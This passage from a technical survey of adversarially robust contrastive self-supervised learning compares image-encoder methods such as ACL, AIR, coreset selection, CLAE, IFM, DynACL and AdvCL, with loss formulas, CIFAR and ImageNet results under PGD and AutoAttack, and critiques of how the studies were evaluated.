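Encoders trained without negatives provide a further test, since they have no false negatives. Gupta and colleagues attacked several published ImageNet encoders using AutoAttack with a budget of only a quarter of 1/255:

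| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Uses negatives | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | 76.71% | 16.16% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 68.95% | 4.41% |
| SwAV, which clusters images | No | 75.34% | 10.81% |
| BYOL | No | 74.56% | 17.34% |

BYOL is as robust as the supervised network, while SimCLR is much less robust. SwAV falls in between. It has no negatives, but it forces its clusters to be equal in size, which also spreads the features evenly. The results are less clear for vision transformers. DINO, which has no negatives, beats the supervised network in this test (51.46% against 46.99%) but keeps only about half as much accuracy under PGD at 1/255 (14.14% against 27.53%).

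All these encoders are extremely fragile by the usual standard. At 8/255, even supervised networks score about zero without adversarial training, so better class separation alone would not make an encoder robust, though it might make adversarial training more effective. Gupta and colleagues gradually removed likely false negatives during training. They report that this closed up to 68% of the robustness gap between contrastive and supervised training and improved RoCL and ACL by about 5% on average.

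Negatives therefore give an attack a useful direction, as the poor results of untargeted attacks on BYOL and SimSiam suggest, but they also push apart images that a classifier needs to keep close together. The semi-supervised attack by Zhang, Wu and Yang avoids most of this conflict, but it needs some labels.

### Making attacks have the same effect on every view

Another approach keeps ACL's pairs and adds a condition on how the attack affects them. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide an image into content, such as the dog in a photograph, and style, such as the cropping and colour. Only content should matter for later tasks, so they conclude that an attack should disturb an image's features equally in both of its views, which differ only in style.

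For each image $x$ with view $x^u$ and attacked view $\tilde{x}^u$, they compute

$$P_u(x) = \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(\tilde{x}^u))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),f(\tilde{x}^u_k))/\tau}}\cdot\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}^u),f(x^u))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}^u_k),f(x^u_k))/\tau}}.$$

Here $f$ includes the projection head. The sums run over the images in the batch, each compared only with its own attacked view. The first factor is therefore high if the attacked view stays closer to the original photograph than is usual in the batch, and the second is high if it stays close to its own clean view. Adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR) penalises any difference between the scores for the two views:

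$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AIR}} = \sum_x P_1(x)\log\frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)}.$$

A collapsed encoder would make this zero, so AIR works only as an addition to a contrastive loss. Xu and colleagues add it to ACL's loss twice, once with attacked views and once with $\varepsilon = 0$, each with a weight of 0.5. They also add it to DynACL, Luo and colleagues' version of ACL that weakens the random augmentations as training goes on. These are their AutoAttack results after SLF, first without AIR and then with it.

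| Pretraining → test dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | ACL | 78.27% → 80.03% | 37.39% → 38.89% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 75.39% → 78.08% | 45.05% → 45.17% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | ACL | 32.61% → 39.45% | 9.98% → 11.04% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | ACL | 56.53% → 61.91% | 25.41% → 28.00% |

AIR improves clean accuracy more than robust accuracy, and it helps most when the encoder moves to a new dataset, as expected if it makes the features less dependent on style. After AFF on CIFAR-10, it changes robust accuracy by less than half a point for both methods. Most of the benefit comes from the part with attacked views, which on its own raised ACL's robust accuracy to 38.70%, compared with 37.51% for the part with clean views alone.

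Xu and colleagues repeated the finetuning three times but not the pretraining. Their error margins of about 0.05 points leave out the variation between pretraining runs, so a gain as small as DynACL's 0.12 points could easily be due to chance.

### Training on fewer images

Pretraining a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ACL takes 42.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5.2 hours for supervised adversarial training (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*). Replacing PGD with a one-step attack halves ACL's pretraining time but leaves the model with 0.00% robust accuracy after SLF.

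The same group's alternative is to train on a coreset, a small subset that stands in for the whole dataset. Their method, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), looks for the images that would do most to steady the features under attack. It needs no labels. Let $U$ be a small set of unlabelled validation images, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}(U;\theta)$ measure how far an attack can move the network's outputs for them. This is the earlier quantity $r(x)$ summed over $U$, with the KL divergence in place of the Euclidean distance. The method seeks the subset $S$, containing a fraction $k$ of the training set $X$, for which a single training step reduces this quantity most:

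$$S^* = \arg\min_{S\subseteq X,\;|S|= k|X|}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}\big(U;\,\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}(S;\theta)\big).$$

Trying every subset is impossible, so RCS builds one greedily from whole batches. It computes the training gradient of each batch and picks the batch whose gradient is closest in direction to the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RD}}$. After a trial step with that batch, it recomputes the validation gradient and picks again. RCS trains on all the images for the first 100 epochs and then selects a new subset every 20 epochs. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the greedy choice can be than the best one, but its error term grows with the number of images selected, so the experiments are better evidence that the method works.

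| ACL on CIFAR-10, SLF | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 42.8 hours | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| Random 20% | 11.8 hours | 72.01% | 29.87% |
| RCS, 20% | 13.0 hours | 75.96% | 37.21% |
| RCS, 20%, after 300 full epochs | 19.6 hours | 78.18% | 39.01% |

RCS lowers robust accuracy by two points when it cuts training time by 70%, and by almost nothing when it cuts training time by 54%. Training on a random subset lowers robust accuracy by more than nine points. The images RCS picks most frequently are ones with complex backgrounds that are hard to tell from the subject.

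The 39.19% figure for all images comes from the same published ACL weights that scored 37.39% in the AIR experiments, with the same attack and the same kind of finetuning. This 1.8-point difference is larger than AIR's whole gain for ACL on CIFAR-10. A lead of a point or two between separate publications therefore means little, which matters when judging the smaller gains from new loss functions. Comparisons within one set of experiments are safer.

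With RCS, Xu and colleagues could also run ACL on ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. They estimated that ACL on the full dataset would take 650 hours on four processors. Using 5% of the images at a time took 112 hours, less than the 147 hours for ordinary contrastive learning on all of them. After AFF on CIFAR-10, the RCS encoder reached 52.21% robust accuracy, compared with 50.12% for random subsets and 49.71% for ordinary contrastive pretraining. They never ran ACL on the full dataset, so how much robustness is lost by using subsets at this scale is unknown.

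## Adversarial views and hard negatives used to improve accuracy

RoCL, ACL and their variants raise the contrastive loss during training so that the encoder resists attacks. Other methods use much the same min-max problem to produce harder training examples, with the aim of improving accuracy on ordinary images. The names and formulas are so alike that readers can easily mistake a gain in accuracy for a gain in robustness.

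Two checks distinguish methods that aim at robustness from those that aim at accuracy. The first is whether the training perturbation is bounded by the budget used at test time, such as 8/255 per pixel value. The second is whether the researchers attacked the finished encoder and reported its robust accuracy. Qi and Shah note that methods that alter features instead of pixels usually aim at accuracy, but three of the methods below alter pixels and also aim at accuracy.

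### CLAE

In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) built CLAE on SimCLR and similar methods. Of the methods in this section, CLAE looks most like a defence, but they state that their goal is better features, not robustness.

InfoNCE has the form of a classification loss in which the features of other views act as the classifier's weights. CLAE perturbs the views that supply those weights. If $x_k$ is a view of image $k$, the inner problem is

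$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_B}\;\sum_i -\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_i+\delta_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(x_k+\delta_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch and each $\delta_k$ has a size limit of $\varepsilon$. A perturbed copy is the positive for its own view and a negative for every other view, so one perturbation can make it harder in both roles.

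CLAE takes a single step of the fast gradient sign method, starting from the view itself. With features of length 1, the similarity between the view and its copy starts at its maximum of 1, where its gradient is zero, so only the negatives determine the direction of the step. Ho and Vasconcelos write the limit as an $\ell_2$ bound, but a sign step changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, which makes it an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. Their best setting, $\varepsilon = 0.03$, is about 7.7/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This is almost exactly the usual test budget, so CLAE roughly passes the first check and fails only the second.

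The encoder then trains on the sum of two losses, one for the usual pair of clean views and one for a view paired with its own attacked copy. As in ACL, clean and attacked images go through separate normalisation layers. The table gives the clean accuracy of a linear classifier on a frozen ResNet-18.

| SimCLR with CLAE | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 83.27% | 53.79% | 40.11% |
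| $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 83.32% | 55.52% | 41.62% |
| $\varepsilon = 0.07$ | 83.13% | 54.96% | 41.46% |

CLAE improves accuracy by about 1.5 points on the two harder datasets but not on CIFAR-10. The baseline is rather weak, since Kim and colleagues' SimCLR reached 91.25% on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. Undertraining doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, though, because CLAE after 400 epochs beat plain SimCLR after 500.

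The larger perturbation gave lower accuracy on all three datasets, and replacing the single-step attack with PGD, a stronger attack, made the gain slightly smaller.

### Learned negatives, masks and views

AdCo drops the image from the inner problem. It builds on MoCo v2, which stores the features of 65,536 earlier views in a queue and uses them as negatives. With a batch of 256, each training step replaces only one in 256 of them, so most are out of date. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *AdCo*, treat the stored vectors $n_k$ as free parameters and update all of them at every step to raise the contrastive loss:

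$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|n_1\|_2=\dots=\|n_K\|_2=1}\mathcal{L}(\theta, n_1,\dots,n_K), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n_k}=\frac{1}{N\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(n_k\mid q_i)\,q_i .$$

Here $q_i$ is the feature vector of view $i$, and $p(n_k\mid q_i)$ is the softmax probability assigned to negative $n_k$ for that view. Each negative moves towards a weighted average of the current views, with the most weight on the views that give it the highest probability. The only constraint is that the negative vectors have length 1. They need not correspond to any possible image, so a pixel budget does not apply.

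On ImageNet, AdCo raised linear accuracy from 67.5% to 68.6% after 200 epochs and from 71.1% to 72.8% after 800, with little extra computation. The result may depend on tuning. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) later compared the two methods AdCo and MoCo v2 on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* and measured 78.9% for AdCo and 80.4% for MoCo v2. They suggest that AdCo scored lower partly because they had tuned the shared settings on MoCo v2.

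ADIOS changes the image by hiding parts of it. Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, train a second network to divide each image into $N$ masks. The encoder learns to match a masked view with an unmasked one, and the masking network learns to make this harder:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\max_{\text{masks}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathcal{L}^{(n)}-\frac{\lambda}{\sin(\pi a_n)}\right).$$

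In this formula, $\mathcal{L}^{(n)}$ is the SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam loss with mask $n$, and $a_n$ is the mask's average value over the image, from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, one mask could hide the whole image and make the task impossible. The fraction $1/\sin(\pi a_n)$ is 1 for a mask that covers half the image, 6.4 for one that covers 5%, and grows without limit as coverage approaches 0 or 100%. The penalty limits the area of a mask, but the mask can still black out individual pixels completely.

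The masks ADIOS learns tend to follow objects or their parts. On a reduced-size ImageNet100 with a ResNet-18, ADIOS raised BYOL's accuracy from 56.3% to 61.4%. Averaged over SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL, accuracy was 59.2% with learned masks, 57.0% with no masks, and 43.7% with random masks that hide 75% of the image, so the choice of what to hide matters a great deal in this set-up. A version that uses one mask per step needs less compute but was less consistent. On full-size ImageNet100, it raised BYOL from 74.3% to 80.8% but lowered SimCLR from 77.5% to 76.1%.

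Viewmaker networks have a different purpose, which is to replace the random cropping and recolouring that people design by hand. A network $V$ receives an image $x$ and some random noise, and outputs a perturbation. Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, train it to raise SimCLR's loss while the encoder learns to lower it. Each view is

$$x + \frac{\varepsilon\, n}{\|V(x)\|_1}\,V(x),$$

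where $n$ is the number of values in the image. The scaling fixes the total change, so the average change per value is $\varepsilon = 0.05$, or about 13/255. The network may spread this evenly or concentrate it, for example by changing one value in twenty by the full range from black to white. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that this partial masking does some of the work of cropping.

With only the viewmaker's views, a ResNet-18 reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.2% for SimCLR's hand-designed views and 52.01% for random noise of the same size. Adding the viewmaker to cropping and flipping raised accuracy from 73.2% to 83.1%, but adding it to the full set of hand-designed views gave almost no improvement.

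### Hard negatives and shortcuts

An encoder can also get harder examples without any perturbation, by paying more attention to the negatives it finds difficult. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, draw negatives $x^-$ for an image $x$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{\beta f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\,p(x^-),$$

where $p$ is the ordinary distribution of images. With $\beta = 0$, all negatives count equally. With $\beta = 1$, a negative whose dot product with $x$ is higher by 1 counts 2.7 times as much. In practice the method reweights the negatives already in the batch, which takes two extra lines of code.

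The most similar negatives are also the most likely to be false negatives. The method subtracts an estimate of the false negatives' contribution, and Yu and colleagues' loss also uses this correction. Because the correction is approximate, a very large $\beta$ can hurt more than it helps.

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ grows, the loss approaches the value of a min-max problem. The inner maximisation finds the worst possible distribution of negatives, requiring only that they come from other classes. These negatives are existing photographs, whereas an attack searches for the worst case among altered copies of one photograph, most of which the encoder will never see in training.

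Kalantidis and colleagues' MoCHi makes new hard negatives by mixing the features of existing examples. According to the comparison by Hu and colleagues, MoCHi scored 68.0% on ImageNet after 200 epochs, half a point above MoCo v2. After 800 epochs, it scored 68.7%, 2.4 points below MoCo v2.

Harder negatives can help an encoder learn some image properties but make it worse at learning others. Robinson, Sun and colleagues demonstrated this using artificial images with ten possible colours, shapes and textures. SimCLR learned colour well but shape and texture badly when trained with easy negatives, while hard negatives improved shape and texture but worsened colour. The contrastive loss allows this because an encoder can tell images apart by one property and ignore the rest, which the researchers call a shortcut. They prove under simplified assumptions that an encoder that ignores a property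 can reach the same minimum loss as one that represents it.

Their remedy, implicit feature modification (IFM), perturbs the features directly. For a view with features $v$, it moves the positive's features $v^+$ and each negative's features $v^-$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm to raise the loss. This inner problem has an exact solution:

$$v^+ \leftarrow v^+ - \varepsilon v, \qquad v^- \leftarrow v^- + \varepsilon v .$$

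The perturbation lowers the positive's similarity to $v$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's by $\varepsilon$, so computing it takes no gradient steps. The earlier example had one negative, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a temperature of 0.5. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2 and raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.26. The encoder trains on the average of the ordinary and perturbed losses.

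On the artificial images, IFM improved recognition of colour, shape and texture together. On ImageNet100, it raised MoCo v2's accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%, averaged over five runs. The perturbed loss alone was no better than the ordinary loss on other datasets, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two losses.

### Evidence about robustness to attacks

Robust accuracy is almost entirely missing from this work. The table lists the closest test that each publication reports.

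| Method | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLAE | One-step attack made without labels | Classifier's accuracy falls by 20% |
| AdCo | None reported | None reported |
| ADIOS | Photographs with altered foregrounds or backgrounds | Accuracy 1.1 to 2.5 points higher than without masks |
| Viewmaker | Blur, noise and other common corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 71.4%, against 77.1% for hand-designed views and 79.8% for both |
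| IFM | $\ell_\infty$ attack, compared with ACL | ACL improves robust accuracy, IFM improves clean accuracy |

Only the comparison of IFM with ACL measures robust accuracy in the usual sense. The ADIOS and viewmaker results concern changes that were not chosen to make the network fail. The CLAE figure mostly reflects a weak attack. Ho and Vasconcelos do not give the perturbation size, and they note that adversarial examples made without labels did much less damage than attacks on supervised networks usually do. PGD with labels leaves an ordinary SimCLR encoder with almost no accuracy.

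The closest evidence on hard-negative weighting comes from Yu and colleagues' asymmetric loss, which weights negatives in a similar way. But they applied it while training on adversarially perturbed images, so their robust accuracy is weak evidence of what the weighting would do alone.

Adversarial views can raise clean accuracy without giving much robustness. The simplest case is training with small perturbations. An encoder trained on views altered by at most 1/255 may still learn to rely less on a shortcut, which helps on clean images. Suppose a classifier using this encoder has a margin of 1.2 and a weight difference of norm 2, and an attack of 1/255 moves the features by 0.3. The attack can lower the margin by at most 0.6, so it cannot change the decision. If the movement grows in proportion to the perturbation size, a test attack of 8/255 moves the features by 2.4 and could lower the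 margin by 4.8, which is enough to change the decision.

CLAE probably also has little robustness, even though its budget is not small, judging by three results from similar methods. ACL lost all its robust accuracy when Xu and colleagues replaced PGD with a one-step attack, which CLAE also uses. In RoCL, pairing an attacked view with the view it came from, as CLAE does, lowered robust accuracy by almost seven points. ACL's encoder, though trained with PGD, had almost no robust accuracy when it used its clean normalisation layers. Separate normalisation layers let clean images benefit from the shared weights without making the network robust on the clean path. Running AutoAttack on a CLAE encoder would show whether it is robust.

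Experiments with IFM give more direct evidence that fragile features survive. Robinson, Sun and colleagues altered training images with small gradient-sign steps until a linear classifier on the encoder assigned each one a randomly chosen label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those random labels. The labels look wrong to a person, so the new classifier can do well on normal test images only by using the features that the small perturbations changed. Its accuracy averaged 56.7% over four datasets with SimCLR and 55.5% with IFM. IFM had improved the robust features but left the fragile ones almost as useful as before, so an attack can still exploit them.

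IFM's feature perturbations are small compared with the effect of a pixel attack. IFM moves features of length 1 by 0.05 to 0.2, while two such vectors at right angles are 1.4 apart. Petrov and Kwiatkowska found that a pixel attack on ordinary MoCo v2 typically moves an image's features further than the distance between the features of almost any two photographs. Training with IFM encourages a slightly wider gap between the features of different images, but it does not limit how far a change in the pixels can move those features.

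## How strongly to augment the images

RoCL and ACL took their random cropping and recolouring from SimCLR, whose designers had chosen them for clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues argue that these augmentations largely explain why encoders trained this way are less robust than networks trained with supervised adversarial training. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to group images of the same class. But strong augmentation makes the training images unlike the test images and can make images from different classes look alike. Robustness learned on strongly augmented images transfers poorly to ordinary ones.

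### Why contrastive learning needs strong augmentation

SimCLR's contrastive loss uses no class labels, yet the learned features group images by class. One possible explanation is that views of different photographs can look alike. For example, a close crop of one cat's ear can look almost the same as a close crop of another cat's ear, so the encoder gives the two crops similar features. The loss also pulls each crop towards the other views of its own photograph, which brings the two photographs close together even though they were never a positive pair. With only mild crops, no view of one cat resembles a view of the other, and an encoder can reach a low loss without grouping them.

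*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) turns this idea into upper and lower bounds on how well the features work for later tasks. It concludes that strong augmentation is needed to connect images of the same class, but that too much also makes views of different classes overlap.

The best augmentations depend on the images. *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations* (Moummad et al., 2026) reports that on photographs of 4,271 plant species, SimCLR did poorly with only crops and flips, but nearly matched contrastive training with labels when the augmentations were better chosen. *Stronger is not better* (Idris, Mohammed and Fanijo, 2025) reports that the usual strong augmentations do not always improve medical image segmentation.

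### What strong augmentation costs in robustness

Supervised adversarial training usually alters images very little, shifting them by a few pixels and flipping half of them from left to right. Contrastive methods crop a random region, which can be as small as a tenth of the image, and enlarge it to full size. They also change the colours and turn some of the crops grey.

Luo and colleagues measured how far each recipe moves the CIFAR-10 training images from the unaltered test images. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of images within each set to the average similarity between the sets, and is zero when the two distributions match. The gap was about six times as large with contrastive augmentations as with supervised ones, and was small with adversarial perturbations alone. These measurements used raw pixels, but measurements using a pretrained network's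 features showed the same trend.

Luo and colleagues also looked for views that make different classes impossible to separate robustly. If two images from different classes differ by no more than 16/255 in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can turn either one into the image halfway between them, so no classifier can be robust on both. CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are further apart than this, even with the supervised augmentations. But when they made 50 random contrastive views of each training image, the smallest distance between classes fell almost to zero. One likely cause is that some photographs contain completely black or white regions, so a small crop of a bird can be identical to a small crop of a cat.

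The class-distance result is weaker than it sounds, because it is a minimum over 2.5 million views. One pair of black crops would bring it to zero. The result shows that perfect robust accuracy on the training views is impossible, but not that such collisions are common enough to affect the encoder much.

Luo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the test loss that grows with the distance between the augmented and test distributions. When the distance is large, the limit no longer assures good results. Luo and colleagues read it as a guarantee of poor results, which an upper limit can't provide.

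A more direct test is to train with weaker augmentation. Luo and colleagues defined a strength $s$ from 0, which leaves only the flips, to 1, the full contrastive recipe. Lowering $s$ in ACL reduced both the distribution gap and the class overlap, but it also lowered clean accuracy. The best compromise was $s = 0.5$, which reached 41.79% robust accuracy under AutoAttack after SLF, compared with 37.62% for ACL at full strength and 46.23% for supervised adversarial training. The best fixed strength therefore closes about half of the robustness gap between ACL and supervised training. This experiment doesn't show whether the distribution gap or the class overlap reduces robustness, since both shrink together as $s$ falls.

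### DynACL's schedule

DynACL, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, uses strong augmentation first and weak augmentation later. The idea is that the encoder can learn to group images early in training and then become robust on images that look like the test set. If training lasts $T$ epochs and the strength changes every $K$ epochs, the strength at epoch $t$ is

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \frac{K}{T}.$$

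The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With $T = 1{,}000$ and $K = 50$, the strength $s$ falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. It controls all the augmentations except flipping. The smallest crop covers a fraction $1 - 0.9s$ of the image, a view turns grey with probability $0.2s$, and the colour changes become weaker and less frequent as $s$ falls.

DynACL also shifts the balance between ACL's two losses, one for clean pairs and one for attacked pairs:

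$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}} + (1+w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad w = \lambda\,(1-s).$$

The reweighting rate $\lambda$ is 2/3. At epoch 500, the strength is 0.5 and $w$ is 1/3, so the clean loss has weight 2/3 and the adversarial loss 4/3.

| Epoch | Strength | Smallest crop | Chance of a grey view | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
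| 0 | 1 | 10% of the image | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 55% | 10% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 950 | 0.05 | 95.5% | 1% | 0.37 | 1.63 |

By the last 50 epochs, the two views of an image are nearly identical apart from the flip and the attack. The loss then mostly trains the encoder to keep an image's features stable under attack and different from those of other images.

### DynACL++ and its pseudo-labels

Robust contrastive pretraining teaches an encoder to tell individual images apart, but the final task is to tell classes apart. DynACL++ adds a short second stage to address this mismatch. It computes features using the encoder's clean normalisation layers and groups them with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres and moves the centres until they settle. Each image's cluster becomes its pseudo-label. DynACL++ then switches the encoder to its adversarial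 normalisation layers, freezes it, and trains a linear classifier on clean images for 10 epochs. Finally, it trains the encoder and classifier together for 25 epochs with TRADES, a supervised adversarial training method, using the pseudo-labels in place of true labels.

Luo and colleagues tested the two additions separately on CIFAR-10, using SLF and AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
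|---|---|---|
| ACL | 79.32% | 37.62% |
| ACL with pseudo-label stage | 77.40% | 43.24% |
| DynACL (annealing only) | 77.41% | 45.04% |
| DynACL++ (both) | 79.81% | 46.46% |

Annealing adds 7.4 points of robust accuracy. The pseudo-label stage adds 5.6 points without annealing but only 1.4 with it, so the two probably repair some of the same damage. The pseudo-label stage is still useful with annealing because it restores the clean accuracy that annealing loses.

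DynACL also borrows two techniques from BYOL, including a slowly averaged copy of the encoder. Annealing without them still reached 44.92% robust accuracy, so they don't explain the gain in robustness. But clean accuracy was only 75.76% without them, so they offset some of the clean accuracy lost to annealing.

"Annealing" in these results covers both the weaker augmentation and the reweighted losses. With fixed loss weights, DynACL++ reached 44.81% robust accuracy, 1.6 points above ACL with the pseudo-label stage. Reweighting the losses added another 1.65 points, so the augmentation schedule may account for only about half of the benefit of annealing in the complete method. Luo and colleagues did not report the same comparison without pseudo-labels, where the schedule may matter more.

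The details of the schedule matter less. Changing the strength every 1, 25, 50 or 100 epochs gave robust accuracy between 45.77% and 46.46%. Stopping the decline at a strength of 0.3, reached at epoch 700, gave 45.89% robust and 80.14% clean accuracy, so the mildest augmentations at the end of training add little.

Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) removes most of DynACL's advantage over ACL. With AFF, robust accuracy is 49.46% for ACL and 50.54% for DynACL. DynACL++ scores 50.31%, so its pseudo-labels give no further benefit once real labels are available.

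### No robust overfitting

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, supervised adversarial training showed robust overfitting. Its robust accuracy on test images began to fall after about 100 epochs and eventually dropped by 12 points. DynACL's robust accuracy was still rising after 2,000 epochs of pretraining.

ACL's robust accuracy also rose throughout its training, so the annealing is probably not the reason. The contrastive task may be harder to memorise than a fixed set of labels. Not having to stop early is useful when training without labels, because choosing when to stop requires labelled images.

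### AdvCL attacks the unaltered image

Fan and colleagues had already noticed part of the problem. In their view, perturbing a small, enlarged crop is poor preparation for an attack on a whole photograph. Their method, AdvCL, keeps the strong augmentations for the clean views and attacks the unaltered image instead. The encoder can then learn to group images from the strong views while becoming robust on images like those in the test set. (3SAT also attacks only unaltered images.)

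AdvCL trains on four versions of each image $x$: two ordinary random views $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, the attacked image $x+\delta$, and a high-frequency version $x_h$. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine edges and textures. To make $x_h$, AdvCL removes every pattern within a distance of 8 of the centre of the spectrum, where the broadest patterns lie, and turns the rest back into an image. Fan and colleagues chose fine detail because earlier work had linked it to both good generalisation and the changes that attacks make.

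The contrastive loss treats each version as a positive for the other three. AdvCL adds a classification loss on pseudo-labels $c$, with its own attack $\delta'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),\,t'(x),\,x+\delta,\,x_h\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x+\delta',\,c).$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0.2. The pseudo-labels come from k-means on the features of a separate pretrained network. Because the right number of clusters is unknown, AdvCL runs k-means with 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters, gives each clustering its own classifier, and averages the classifiers' losses. The two kinds of attacked image and the clean views each have their own normalisation layers.

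Unlike DynACL++, AdvCL uses pseudo-labels throughout pretraining. It is also much slower. Luo and colleagues report 105 hours of training on one graphics processor, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 30.3 for DynACL++.

Fan and colleagues compared different sets of views on CIFAR-10, using SLF and 20-step PGD.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked view, one clean view | 77.07% | 42.12% |
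| Two attacked views | 73.12% | 42.48% |
| Two attacked views, two clean views | 74.22% | 43.51% |
| Attacked unaltered image, two clean views | 80.17% | 50.19% |
| The same, plus low-frequency version | 79.83% | 49.51% |
| The same, plus high-frequency version | 80.85% | 50.45% |

Moving the attack to the unaltered image accounts for almost the whole improvement. It raises robust accuracy from 42.48% with two attacked views to 50.19%, and clean accuracy by seven points. The clean views account for only about one point of the gain in robustness, as the third row shows. The high-frequency version adds 0.26 points, which could be chance.

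PGD probably exaggerates the benefit of attacking the unaltered image. The complete AdvCL method scores 50.45% under PGD but 42.57% under AutoAttack, while ACL falls only from 42.87% to 39.13%, so AdvCL's lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.4. The table has no AutoAttack results, but the benefit under that attack may be less than half of what the table shows.

### The dispute over AdvCL's clusters

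AdvCL gets its clusters from a network that Fan and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet. Luo and colleagues considered this an unfair advantage over methods that use only CIFAR-10, so they replaced the network with one trained by SimCLR on CIFAR-10 alone. With this change, AdvCL did no better than ACL. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.57% to 37.46%, and its clean accuracy fell from 80.85% to 73.23%.

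Fan and colleagues had tried the same replacement and found almost no effect. With ten clusters, robust accuracy under PGD was 50.10% using a CIFAR-10 network and 50.12% using an ImageNet one. Without pseudo-labels, it was still 48.89%, six points above ACL.

The weaker attack might explain why Fan and colleagues saw no loss of robustness, but it can't explain the difference in clean accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 version reached 80.34% on clean images, seven points more than Luo and colleagues' version, so the two teams' encoders must differ in some other way. The 42.57% and 80.85% that Luo and colleagues list for the ImageNet version exactly match Fan and colleagues' published figures, which suggests that Luo and colleagues copied them and so compared their own rerun with another team's result. Fan and colleagues reported the best model they obtained in each setting, whereas Luo and colleagues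 reported the last one.

Some of the five-point difference may therefore come from how the models were trained and selected rather than from the ImageNet images. An AutoAttack result for Fan and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 version would resolve much of this uncertainty. Until then, it is unclear how much AdvCL improves on ACL without extra data.

### Whether weaker augmentation hurts transfer

If weak augmentation late in training fits the encoder more closely to its training images, the encoder might do worse on other datasets. Xu and colleagues evaluated the published ACL and DynACL encoders on several datasets with SLF and AutoAttack, which provides a test of this.

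| Pretraining → test dataset | Clean, ACL → DynACL | Robust, ACL → DynACL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 78.27% → 75.39% | 37.39% → 45.05% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | 45.70% → 45.67% | 15.78% → 19.31% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 32.61% → 27.66% | 9.98% → 11.01% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 56.53% → 52.45% | 25.41% → 28.52% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 60.90% → 59.12% | 18.72% → 25.23% |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 46.19% → 47.54% | 21.77% → 23.17% |

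DynACL is more robust in every row. But its gain drops from 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.1 points on STL-10 and one point on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy falls by four or five points on those datasets. The pattern is less clear for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-100, which gain more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100.

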